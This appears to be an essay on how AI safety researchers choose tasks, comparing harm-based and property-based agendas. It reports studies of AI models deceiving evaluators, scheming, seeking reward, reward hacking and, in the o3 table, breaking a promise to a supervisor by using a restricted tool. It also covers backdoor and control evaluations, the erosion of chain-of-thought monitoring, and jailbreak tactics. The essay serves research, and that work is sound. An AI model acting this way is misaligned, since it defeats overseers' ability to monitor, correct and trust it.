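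Experts had partly predicted this. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews and other sources in *Loss of Oversight* and concluded that people's ability to oversee AI was likely to erode without effective intervention. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties monitoring depends on were weakening faster than they had anticipated.

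Research at OpenAI suggests that the trend will continue. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models that predict text better after initial training also reason better without writing their reasoning down. Later training by trial and error can increase a model's control over the reasoning it does write. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

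None of these changes is an incident under the usual definitions, so a project to reverse them would score zero. A weaker monitor might even lower the number of recorded incidents, because developers also use monitoring to find out what their agents have done. Someone looking only at the count could then conclude that the agents had become safer.

The institute avoids this mistake by measuring the safeguard directly. But to compare a weakening monitor with fake court citations, a researcher would also need to know how often agents will attempt something harmful and how much damage they could do, which for advanced systems can only be forecast.

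### Multiplying probability by severity

One way to include harms that nobody has seen yet is to estimate how likely each one is and multiply by how bad it would be. *Which AI Safety Benchmark Do We Need Most in 2025?* uses this approach to decide which safety benchmarks researchers should build. It starts from a table by the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, which describes a median case of each risk and gives it a rough probability and a severity score. The post's authors then rate how well existing benchmarks cover the risk, from 0 to 10, and calculate

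need for a benchmark = probability × severity × (10 − coverage)

Five of the published rows are below, with simpler names for the risks.

| Risk | Probability | Severity | Expected severity | Coverage | Need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided social media feeds | 75% | 30 | 22.5 | 0 | 225 |
| Power concentrated in AI companies | 65% | 20 | 13 | 0 | 130 |
| Gradual loss of human control | 60% | 50 | 30 | 7 | 90 |
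| Easier access to weapons of mass destruction | 25% | 90 | 22.5 | 8 | 45 |
| AI causing suffering on a massive scale | 5% | 200 | 10 | 6 | 40 |

Loss of control has the highest expected severity, but its need score is well below that of social media feeds because the paper rates existing benchmarks 7 out of 10 for covering it. The only work it lists in support of that rating is Anthropic's research on sabotage. With a rating of 2, loss of control would have scored 240 and come first. The paper acknowledges that these judgements are subjective.

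The severity scores matter just as much. Suffering on a massive scale gets 200 and civilian casualties from autonomous weapons in local conflicts get 20, but many people would say the first is far more than ten times as bad. Raising its score to 2,000 would give it a need of 400 and put it at the top of the ranking.

Using a median case can also hide rare disasters. In the earlier example, the median failure does one unit of harm, so a table of median cases would miss nearly all the expected harm. CeSIA's table partly avoids this by giving some extreme outcomes their own rows, but that works only for disasters someone has thought of. One reader objected that the list left out a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities, which would make every other risk worse. The reply was that raising the probability of each risk could probably account for it.

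The formula also treats a lack of benchmarks as though building one would remove the risk. Power concentration gets a coverage score of 0 because it was judged impossible to assess, and this makes a new benchmark look very valuable. The proposed benchmark is an index of how many companies make the best models. Such an index might be useful, but it would not by itself reduce any company's power.

Someone who uses a table like this is probably no longer following the impact rule. The rule is for choosing among present failures, and a 60% chance that humans will gradually lose control is not a present failure. The impact formula always involves forecasts, since a researcher has to estimate next year's harm and how much of it a project could remove. But people can check those forecasts fairly soon, while nobody can check the 60% estimate in time to change a one-year project. Jones and colleagues,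 for example, could compare their forecasts with the results from 90,000 queries, and anyone can count next year's court cases.

Jones and colleagues' method seems compatible with the impact rule, because it estimates how often a present model will fail. The CeSIA table still measures harm, but it relies on arguments about future systems for its more distant risks, as the property rule does. Unlike the property rule, the table doesn't identify something to study. A researcher who accepts every number in its row on loss of control still has to decide which features of a system would cause loss of control and what experiment could test for them.

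## How is a research task derived from a property expected of advanced systems?

Researchers can get from a worry such as loss of control to an experiment in five steps:

1. Name a property that an AI system could have.
2. Argue that more capable systems will have it, or will have more of it.
3. Argue that it would make those systems less safe.
4. Find a setting in which some version of the property appears in today's models.
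5. Define a measurement, so that different people can run the same test and compare results.

The project on test recognition follows this pattern. More capable models will probably recognise tests more often, because spotting an artificial scenario takes general knowledge and attention to detail. This matters for safety because such models could pass their tests and then behave worse in use. The experiment by peralice supplied the last two steps, the setting and the measurement. It used a task with a tempting way to cheat and measured how much less a model cheated when it knew the task was a test.

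The task is useful only if every step holds. Suppose a researcher is 80% sure that advanced systems will have a property, 80% sure that it would be dangerous and 80% sure that the present setting captures it. If these judgements are independent, the chance that all three are right is about 51%. Those may still be good odds for a research project, but careful measurement can't make up for a weak argument in an earlier step.

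### How research agendas state the rule

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) give a short version of the property rule. They focus on cases where greater capabilities "can be expected to decrease safety", or where a problem is likely to get harder within the decade for some other reason. This leads them to four areas: making models withstand attacks and unusual events, monitoring models, aligning them with human values, and using machine learning against wider dangers such as cyberattacks.

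Their arguments that particular problems will get worse vary in strength. For honesty, they could cite a measured trend of larger models repeating more common misconceptions. Their arguments about misuse detection and rare events seem plausible but aren't based on measurements. They reason that criminals will use better AI to avoid getting caught, and that future systems will work in larger and more connected environments, where accidents can be more extreme.

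Hendrycks and colleagues argue for starting work before the problems arrive, citing a report for the US Department of Defense that places about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development. The internet's designers built it without security in mind, and decades of patches have not fully secured it. People also need time to find flaws in solutions. Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem passed peer review and stood for years before anyone noticed the mistake.

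Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, turned the rule into conditions for funding in 2021, when it offered up to $1 million per project for work on alignment. It was worried that AI systems more capable than humans would acquire undesirable objectives and seek power. From there it reasoned back to four ways in which training with human evaluators could go wrong:

- The system's behaviour is too complex for people to evaluate.
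- The system deceives its evaluators.
- It behaves well in training but competently pursues a different objective elsewhere.
- It behaves well in training on purpose, so that people will deploy it.

Open Philanthropy required applicants to explain how their results would help avoid such failures or otherwise make a loss of human influence less likely. It told them to spend most of the proposal on the project itself, but said it would examine this explanation critically.

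For projects on measuring risks, the call listed some topics and also invited proposals about other failures that met three conditions. The failure had to appear, or plausibly appear, in large deep-learning systems. The applicant had to argue or demonstrate that it would get worse as systems became more capable. The failure also had to have some connection to the alignment problem, such as people giving inadequate feedback. Invented legal citations would easily meet the first condition but would less easily meet the second, since they may already be in decline.

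The call then gave five criteria for judging measurement proposals: the work should anticipate future problems, the measurement should capture what it was supposed to capture, the topic should be relevant to the long-term safety of AI, the data should be varied enough to support general conclusions, and the methods should be sound, including proper controls. A thought experiment or a single anecdote didn't count as a measurement. If only anecdotes existed about a problem, any systematic study would be an advance, and one that showed how the problem changed with model size would be better. A study that tested for deception and found none could also be valuable.

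One of the call's examples shows how to measure a vague property. A model is misaligned with a user's intent if it understands the request and could give a better answer, but gives a worse one anyway. A researcher can test for this by asking a coding assistant to continue both a professional's program and a beginner's. If it writes correct code for the professional but makes mistakes for the beginner, the difference between its scores on the two programs roughly measures the ability it has but doesn't use.

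By 2025 Open Philanthropy had become more specific. It planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months on projects in 21 research areas. Its guide to those areas, *TAIS RFP*, marks favourites with a star and topics that face a high bar with a dagger. The dagger topics include conceptual work on the risks and new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence.

One starred area is the search for inputs that make models break their developers' rules. Projects in this area must look for "competent" violations, in which the model takes actions that achieve some undesirable goal, ideally over several steps or in several versions of the situation. Hallucinations, misunderstandings and honest mistakes don't qualify, because Open Philanthropy expects them to disappear as models become more capable. It also prefers behaviour that developers have clearly tried to forbid, since this gives better evidence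 of how well training works when developers are really trying.

The citation project would therefore be ineligible in this area, even if it helped many courts. In 2021 its author could have tried to argue that the problem would get worse. The 2025 guide already makes the argument about capability, so eligibility depends heavily on the distinction between competent and incompetent failures. Researchers can test some claims about how capability affects a problem by comparing safety scores across models of different ability.

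The 2025 call also funds work on properties that models don't yet have. In research on backdoors, for example, one team trains a model to misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger, and others try to detect or remove the backdoor. The guide compares this to a medical challenge trial, in which doctors infect volunteers to test a treatment. In a control evaluation, a "red team" directs an AI's attempts to sabotage its developers, while a "blue team" tries to get useful work out of it safely. Researchers can do both kinds of project without first finding a model that is naturally treacherous.

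The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, wants to prevent advanced AI systems from deliberately creating suffering on an enormous scale when they come into conflict with each other. Mia Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* proposes identifying properties that would make such conflict more likely, developing ways to measure them, and then using today's models to find out how training and prompts affect them. One such property is spite, a preference for frustrating others' preferences. In one experiment, a researcher trains a model to be spiteful in simple games and tests whether it becomes spiteful in other settings.

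Taylor's agenda lists properties, such as spite, that would be dangerous in advanced systems, without assuming that these systems will have them. Researchers would use experiments to find out how the properties might arise. This approach allows more tasks than Open Philanthropy's 2021 conditions did, so the agenda needs other ways to narrow them down. For instance, Taylor excludes dangerous capabilities such as autonomy because other groups are already developing tests for them.

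Researchers can't realistically simulate a conflict between two powerful AI systems, so they can't check directly whether a test for spite would predict what happens in one. Taylor suggests checking whether the test predicts behaviour in other situations researchers can create. Even so, Taylor is fairly uncertain that the results will apply to advanced systems and puts more weight on the skills researchers will gain. This is a reasonable hedge, but researchers learn something from almost any experiment, so the prospect of gaining skills gives little guidance on which one to run.

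### Supervising a model that knows more than its supervisors

Sandwiching is probably the clearest example of a research task derived from an expected property, which is that advanced systems will know more than their supervisors. The reason to expect this is that a system that is better than people at most things will know things they don't.

The argument that this is dangerous depends on how developers train models. A common method is to have people rate a model's answers and then train it to produce answers they would rate highly. In the 2021 call, Cotra explains that this could stop working when raters don't understand what the AI has done. They would give a low score to an AI that made money by blatant theft, but they might approve a set of financial contracts too complicated for them to recognise as theft. They could reject everything they didn't understand, but this would make the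 AI much less useful, and its owner might lose out to a competitor who trained an AI just to maximise profit.

If a model knew more than everyone, no one could tell whether a new method of supervising it had worked. To study this problem with present models, Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposes using a model "sandwiched" between two groups of people, one that knows less than the model and one that knows more. The less knowledgeable group supervises the model, and the experts provide a standard for judging how well the supervisors did.

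For example, expert programmers might train a model to solve short coding puzzles. People who can't program would then try to train it to the same standard. They could get help from other AI models, divide the problem into smaller pieces or have the model explain its work more simply. They couldn't ask the experts, because the supervisors of an advanced system would have none to ask. Cotra suggests similar projects on physics questions and on translation by people who barely know one of the languages.

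Researchers often express the result as the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

share recovered = (score with the method − starting score) ÷ (best achievable score − starting score)

In sandwiching, the best achievable score is the one the model reaches with expert supervision. If the model starts at 40 and reaches 80 with experts and 70 with non-experts, the non-experts have recovered 75% of the 40-point gap.

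Cotra's derivation also rules out many similar-sounding projects. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, is a poor subject because the rules determine who won, so its training doesn't depend on human judgement. Most work on self-driving cars is unsuitable for a similar reason, since engineers can write down measures such as the distance to other cars. Cotra wants "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving health advice, where nobody can write a formula for a good answer. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, seemed to have been trained on enough text to give better medical advice than strangers on Reddit, but it tended to imitate a random internet user.

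The case for doing this early is that engineers usually make progress by building prototypes. Cotra hopes that starting early would also let researchers encounter the most serious problems while models are still too weak to cause a catastrophe. One of these problems is the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop doing so.

Bowman and colleagues ran the first test of sandwiching in 2022. Participants used a chatbot that was often wrong to help them answer difficult exam questions and questions about long texts they had little time to read. The tests' answer keys served as a substitute for the experts. People who could question the chatbot did considerably better than the chatbot or people alone. This was encouraging, but the chatbot wasn't trying to mislead anyone, and an advanced system might.

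*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) uses sandwiching for a slightly different problem, in which experts can judge a model's work but don't have time to judge much of it. Ye and Benton trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write short stories, and a larger one, Claude Haiku 4.5, to plan experiments in alignment research. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert in each case.

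A weaker model did most of the grading. When Ye and Benton trained against its grades alone, the grades went up but the expert soon rated the work worse. Stopping training at the best point recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for research plans. They then asked the expert for written feedback at intervals and used it to retrain the weak grader. For research plans, this recovered the whole gap with a tenth of the expert judgements that direct training needed. For stories, it recovered about 80% of the gap with as few as a twentieth of the judgements, or all of it with a third.

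Adding the expert's advice to the weak grader's instructions, without retraining it, worked less well, recovering at most about 35% of the gap in either setting. For research plans, this was no better than using the original instructions.

These are large savings, but the study departs from Cotra's design because the expert gives feedback during training. The method therefore still needs someone who can recognise good work. It helps with a model that produces more than experts can read, which is a different property from knowing more than any expert. The expert, a Claude model, also supplies the final scores, so recovering 100% of the gap means that the plans score well with that particular model. A human alignment researcher might not find them equally good.

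### Measuring whether a model tries to please its grader

In sandwiching, researchers create the present version of the problem themselves by choosing the supervisors. They can also look for an expected property in models as developers train them. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced a move towards this approach in the organisation's research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers don't share. Apollo had mostly tested existing models for scheming, but it says such tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". It now gives priority to working out whether and how scheming will arise in future models.

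In July, researchers at Apollo and OpenAI published *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which presents a way to measure a related property called reward-seeking. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but stray text mentions a grader that rewards even ones, and the model answers 4.

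Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates them with two examples. A well-known game-playing program learned to spin a boat in circles because this earned points. It was reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of reward. A model might instead consider faking its way past some software tests and decide not to, because a grader would probably notice. This model is reward-seeking, but it behaves exactly as the developers wanted, so it would never appear in an incident database.

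Højmark and colleagues expect more reward-seeking in future models for several reasons. Developers are doing much more reinforcement learning, and working out what the grader rewards earns high scores in many different tasks. Models are also getting better at understanding their situation, which makes this strategy easier to discover. Ordinary training may not remove it, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards gets the same score as one that aims to do the task well.

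The two models could behave differently once the grader is absent or makes mistakes. A reward-seeking model might also do well in safety tests only because it has worked out what the testers want. If developers trained it to stop a bad behaviour, it might only learn that graders dislike that behaviour in that setting.

The researchers measure reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changes. Telling the model what the grader likes doesn't work well, because the model may not believe the claim or may suspect that it is being tested. When they tried this with GPT-5.5, the model treated the instructions as a test and wrote the code that users were said to prefer. They instead train the model on made-up articles, papers and textbooks that present the claim as fact.

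They begin with harmless matters of coding style. Python programmers can write the same operation as a loop or as a more compact "list comprehension". The researchers make two copies of a model. One learns that graders reward comprehensions while OpenAI's leadership prefers loops, and the other learns the reverse. In a shorter account on OpenAI's blog, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they define the result as

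grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and the leadership doesn't − rate of comprehensions when the leadership wants them and the grader doesn't

If the copies use comprehensions 80% and 30% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap. The test needs someone whose preference conflicts with the grader's, because a model that had only read about a grader's preference for comprehensions might use more of them for other reasons. It might infer that users like them too, or reading so many documents about them might simply make it more likely to produce them.

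The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement-learning run, before any safety training. The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, tended to rise during training. The gap between two other authorities, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little. So the model seems to have become more responsive to graders in particular, not to authority in general.

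In a later, more serious test, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but its task then turns out to require that tool. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

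The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task, so it may already have been acting on something like that belief. The early version broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents. The researchers suspect this was because both sets drew attention to honesty.

The method also gave sensible results for models whose aims the researchers knew. They trained one copy of an open model to please users, another to please graders and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy showed the largest gap in favour of the party it was trained to please. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained a model to reward-hack, and its grader gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed much less in a second model,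 which Redwood considered a weaker reward hacker.

There is less evidence that reinforcement learning generally increases reward-seeking. The o3 result comes from a single run, and the size of the trend varied between tests. In December, vigji tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). This was a training-course project, so it shouldn't count for too much, and Olmo 3 may have had too little of the right kind of training. But it is a reason not to assume that every model will behave like o3.

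### Why training might favour reward-seeking

A theory of when training produces reward-seeking could help explain such differences. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a mathematical framework for how training makes a model's traits more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. Similarly, in an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still outcompete other strategies if training was varied enough.

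Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model initially thinks about its grader in 1 of every 1,000 attempts. Doing so helps slightly in every task, so each round of training multiplies the odds of it by 1.05. After 140 rounds, the model will think about its grader in about 48% of attempts.

Suppose there is also a trick that works in only one kind of task, and the model initially uses it in 1 of every 100 attempts. If all 140 rounds are on that task and the trick helps by the same amount, the model will come to use it in about 90% of attempts. Spreading the training over 100 kinds of task will keep the rate at about 1%, because the model will practise this one only once or twice, but it won't hold back reward-seeking.

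The calculation assumes that thinking about the grader in one task makes a model more likely to do so in others, and that doing so raises its score. If graders rewarded exactly what each task asked for, a model would gain little by thinking about them and might even waste effort. So under this theory, the quality of the graders matters as well as the variety of the tasks.

Some evidence suggests that calculations of this kind can predict the effects of training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics that uses how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning and how much better it scores than the alternatives. After its constant was fitted to a single training run, the equation predicted reward gains that had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. The same approach predicted whether particular kinds of misbehaviour would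 grow or shrink under different reward functions. But it needs a starting rate, which is hard to estimate for a behaviour so rare that nobody has seen it.

Meinke co-wrote both the theory and the o3 study, so they are not fully independent. A direct test would train copies of one model with the same computing power, some on a few kinds of task and others on many, and measure the grader gap in each. If the gap didn't grow with the variety of tasks, the argument for expecting reward-seeking in advanced systems would lose much of its theoretical support.

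## What do agendas built on expected properties miss?

Researchers who carefully choose tasks by the properties they expect of advanced systems can still ignore most of the harm that AI does today. Sometimes they do this on purpose, as when Open Philanthropy excluded hallucinations from one of its research areas. It is more worrying when an agenda unintentionally leaves out a common cause of accidents, or when its tests have little to do with how systems fail in use.

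### Comparing research with recorded harm

One way to look for omissions is to compare what researchers write about with what has gone wrong. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) did this in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* by counting papers. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five leading AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, then used a language model to pick out 1,178 that dealt with safety or reliability.

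The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-stakes uses and harms, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, hallucination and copyright. They divided the credit for joint papers between institutions, and found matches in 67 of 1,527 corporate papers (4%) and 217 of 3,578 academic papers (6%). The companies had produced only eight papers on misinformation and six on behavioural problems such as persuasion. None of the behavioural papers, corporate or academic, was about addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

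These percentages are low partly because they are shares of all generative AI research, including work that only makes models better. Only 16% of the corporate papers and 12% of the academic ones were about safety. By a rough calculation from the published figures, about one in six safety papers matched the search.

The search was also crude. Its medical terms included "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so it could easily miss a paper about patients who ask a chatbot for advice. Its behavioural terms included reward hacking, which many researchers study because of what it might lead to in advanced systems.

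Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering. People use models through products in which other software may block requests, look up documents or check answers. Strauss and colleagues argue that studying models in the laboratory is little help in understanding how the model and this software work together.

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks listed by developers and by researchers with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The developers' risks come from a search of about 460,000 model cards, the short documents that developers publish with their models, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Only 64,116 of the cards had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing substantive. The researchers' risks come from the MIT Risk Repository, which lists 967 risks from 43 academic and industry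 frameworks. A language model sorted the incidents into the repository's seven categories, and the table gives the results for five of them.

| Kind of harm | Share of researchers' listed risks | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 18% | 4% |
| Privacy and security | 12% | 8% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human control over decisions | 7% | 2% |
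| Malicious use | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 6% | 13% |

The first three categories make up 37% of the researchers' list but only 14% of the incidents. Misinformation and malicious use are more common among the incidents than on the list. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15% of incidents. Developers paid even less attention to malicious use, which made up 4% of the risks they mentioned. They wrote mostly about bias and technical limitations, which do cover about half of the incidents.

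Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups overlook harms that depend on how people behave. For researchers, the evidence is stronger on misinformation than on malicious use, where the gap is only five percentage points. The study also isn't really a test of the property rule, because much of what researchers over-represent, such as inequality and environmental damage, isn't a property of an AI system, and someone following the rule would be unlikely to choose it. Rao and colleagues call the researchers' focus forward-looking rather than misplaced, because harms to a whole society take longer to appear.

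A third study, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), examined why systems did harm by assigning a main failure to each of 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children. It attributed 779 (59%) to how people or organisations had deployed a system and 297 (22%) to misuse. Only 196 (15%) were mainly failures of the model's own behaviour, including 47 hallucinations. The remaining 59 involved the handling of private data.

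Two cases show what a benchmark can overlook. At a school near Baltimore, a weapons detector mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. An accuracy test could measure how often the detector makes such mistakes, but it wouldn't reveal that nobody had to check an alert before the police acted on it. In Spain, students used an app to make degrading fake images of their classmates. The victims had never used the app, so a test of the app's effects on its users would not have covered them.

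Tests that score one reply at a time can also miss a companion chatbot that makes a child emotionally dependent over several weeks without ever sending a message that breaks a rule. Jiao and colleagues therefore want tests that cover whole sessions. They also say children's companion apps should alert someone when a user shows signs of self-harm.

The researchers assigned each incident only one main failure, so their figures probably understate the part models played. For example, Snapchat's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The researchers treat this mainly as a breach of what people expect in that setting, but a model that took more account of the user's age might have avoided it. In a sample of 150 incidents, the coders' agreement on the type of failure was 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. By the usual convention, agreement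 below 0.8 justifies only tentative conclusions. Despite its title, the study also didn't check whether the systems involved had passed any benchmarks.

Even so, the general pattern is believable, because Li and colleagues also found that most incidents in a different set of records came from how people used the systems.

### When is a mismatch a mistake?

Counts of papers or listed risks don't measure effort. One paper may take two people a month and another thirty people a year. A company can employ a large team to catch fraudsters without publishing anything, and Strauss and colleagues cite reports that companies increasingly keep their research private. Adding a risk to a list takes less work than writing a paper, and the MIT repository can include the same concern many times because it draws on 43 frameworks.

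Even a perfect measure of effort wouldn't settle the matter. A mismatch between research and recorded harm is an error only if research should follow recorded harm, and followers of the property rule deny that it should.

The impact rule does not require the two to match either, because it ranks projects by how much harm research could remove. That is why voice-cloning fraud came last in the earlier worked example. The same reasoning applies to the incidents involving children. Jiao and colleagues attribute 227 of them mainly to organisations that broke rules or failed to govern their systems properly, and a regulator could probably do more about those than a machine-learning researcher could.

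Researchers may also avoid a problem because AI companies keep the relevant data private. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved researchers access to privacy-protected logs and protecting cooperating companies from some lawsuits.

The comparisons are most useful where they reveal an omission that the property rule can't justify, and fraud seems to be one. More capable models will probably write more convincing messages, imitate voices better and keep up more conversations at once, so fraud is likely to get worse as capability increases. The property rule can lead researchers to study misuse, which Hendrycks and colleagues included in their 2021 agenda. But an agenda that begins with AI systems pursuing their own goals may never consider models that follow a criminal's instructions.

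Strauss and colleagues partly blame such omissions on commercial incentives and on a philosophy of existential risk that, in their view, treats the model itself as the source of danger. Their data can't separate the two explanations, because a paper count doesn't show why anyone chose a topic.

### Causes outside the model

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei and colleagues published in 2016, is one of the best-known lists of research problems in the field. It defines an accident as a case in which a designer had a certain objective in mind, but the system designed and deployed for it produced harmful and unexpected results. It then sorts five problems by where in the technical design process things went wrong:

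- The objective is wrong, so the system does damage on the way to its goal (negative side effects) or resorts to reward hacking.
- The objective is right but too expensive to check often (scalable oversight).
- The system behaves badly because it tries something dangerous while learning (unsafe exploration) or because of distribution shift.

This approach is closer to the property rule than to the impact rule because it starts from ways a learning system could go wrong, not from a record of accidents. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) looked for real cases that fit three of the problems.

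They matched unsafe exploration with companies that improve self-driving cars by testing them on public roads. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had failed to identify a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and the operator, who was supposed to take over, was looking at a phone. Uber managers could review operators' behaviour and notify them of problems, but rarely did. The US National Transportation Safety Board criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture".

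In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the car's Autopilot didn't distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden it, which the technical literature calls safe interruptibility and counts as a safety feature. But investigators found that the driver had relied on Autopilot too much and didn't understand its limits. They also found that Tesla's method of checking drivers' attention by their contact with the steering wheel was ineffective.

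For scalable oversight, Raji and Dobbe chose an IBM Watson system for recommending cancer treatments. A Texas hospital spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law kept the developers from using patients' records, so they trained the system on medical guidelines and journal articles. Its advice was often too general to help. It also couldn't adapt when regulators approved an important new drug based on only 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. The hospital ended the project before doctors were confident enough to use the system on patients. This is close to the problem on the 2016 list, since the developers had to use a substitute for what they wanted to measure. But the cause was a restriction on data, which a better training method might not have solved.

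The problem of side effects assumes that designers don't intend or expect the damage. Raji and Dobbe argue that companies sometimes know about it and go ahead because the damage falls on other people. Netflix released customers' viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations, and a customer then sued over privacy. Raji and Dobbe doubt that the company would have backed down without a law protecting video records. They also count harms from building a system at all, such as low pay for the people who label its training data. A list sorted by technical design errors leaves out both kinds of harm.

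Raji and Dobbe chose a few cases to illustrate the three problems, so their paper doesn't show how often organisational causes matter. It also doesn't show that the technical problems were unimportant. An accident can have several causes, and removing any one of them may prevent it. If Uber's software had recognised the pedestrian, she might have survived despite the failures of the operator and the managers.

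A researcher with only the 2016 list would probably still look for a technical solution, even where requiring managers to watch the recordings would be quicker and cheaper. The property rule can correct some of this. For example, over-reliance could be a good subject to choose under the rule, because people may pay less attention to a system as it becomes more reliable. But a company's safety culture isn't a property of an AI system, so even a good argument about advanced systems can't lead a researcher to it under this rule.

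Raji and Dobbe recommend checking proposed safety problems against real cases as work continues. This would be useful even to someone mainly concerned with advanced systems, because companies will build and run those systems too.

### Defending against an unrealistic attacker

Researchers who follow the property rule can also start from a reasonable worry and end up with a test that is no longer related to it, as work on adversarial examples shows. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for a person to see could make an otherwise accurate image classifier mislabel a picture. This seemed like a serious security weakness, and many researchers began to design defences.

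They soon settled on a standard game. The attacker receives a random image x and may add a change δ to it, as long as the size of the change stays within a limit ε:

attack = the change δ, with size(δ) ≤ ε, that maximises the model's error on x + δ

One common version allows each pixel to change by at most 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. A defence does well if the model still labels most of the altered images correctly. The rules are clear, so different teams can compare their results.

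Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found well over fifty papers whose rules required an attacker's change to an image to be undetectable. They examined the security reasons such papers gave, then looked for a real product or service whose attacker would face that restriction, but didn't find one.

The most popular example was an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. The attacker could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which would work even if the car had a perfect image classifier. Real attackers usually aren't limited to subtle changes. Spammers make their images from scratch, and people who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture heavily to avoid detection because their viewers don't mind.

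A defence against tiny changes can also make a system worse, because many of them lower accuracy on ordinary images. Suppose a defence lowers it by 4 percentage points but raises accuracy on attacked images by 50 points. If all mistakes are equally bad, it helps only when the share of attacked images is more than

4 ÷ (4 + 50) ≈ 7%

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a real example with a similar threshold, 7.1%, for a defence tested on a large collection of photographs. An attacker could also send unaltered images until the model got one wrong. A defence that caused more mistakes on such images would make this easier.

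The defences didn't protect well against other kinds of change either. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best available defence for handwritten digits by altering only the background, so that a person could still read the digit, and it failed every time. When they instead drew lines across the digits at random angles, they typically needed only six tries to cause a mistake.

Goodfellow helped establish the game and co-wrote the criticism of it. Goodfellow agrees that the game doesn't represent a real security problem, but defends it as basic research, calling it "the drosophila of adversarial machine learning" after the fruit fly that geneticists study. On this view, researchers limited the size of the change mainly so that they would know the correct label for each altered image, rather than to hide an attack from people. If the change is small enough, the original label still applies, which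 spared researchers the slow and expensive work of paying people to label every altered image.

This is a good reason to start with the simplified game. But geneticists study fruit flies because many results also hold for other animals, and Goodfellow and colleagues had similarly hoped that a solution to the game would work on other problems. By 2018 the best defences came from training models on the game's own attacks, and these defences didn't seem to work against other kinds of attack. Researchers had also shown that 18 proposed defences were weaker than their inventors had reported.

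### What the image research did for language models

Later evidence on whether the image research was worthwhile is mixed. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025; conference version 2026) report in *Position* that even the problem of small image changes remains largely unsolved after more than a decade. They argue that language models have made the field's problems harder to define, solve and evaluate.

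Much of the older work assumed a limit on what the attacker could do. Someone trying to get dangerous instructions from a chatbot has no reason to keep a prompt close to an original text. They can invent a story, spread the request over several messages or, if the model is open, retrain it. Success is also harder to define. Mislabelling a cat is clearly an error, but people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful, and some automated graders count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack.

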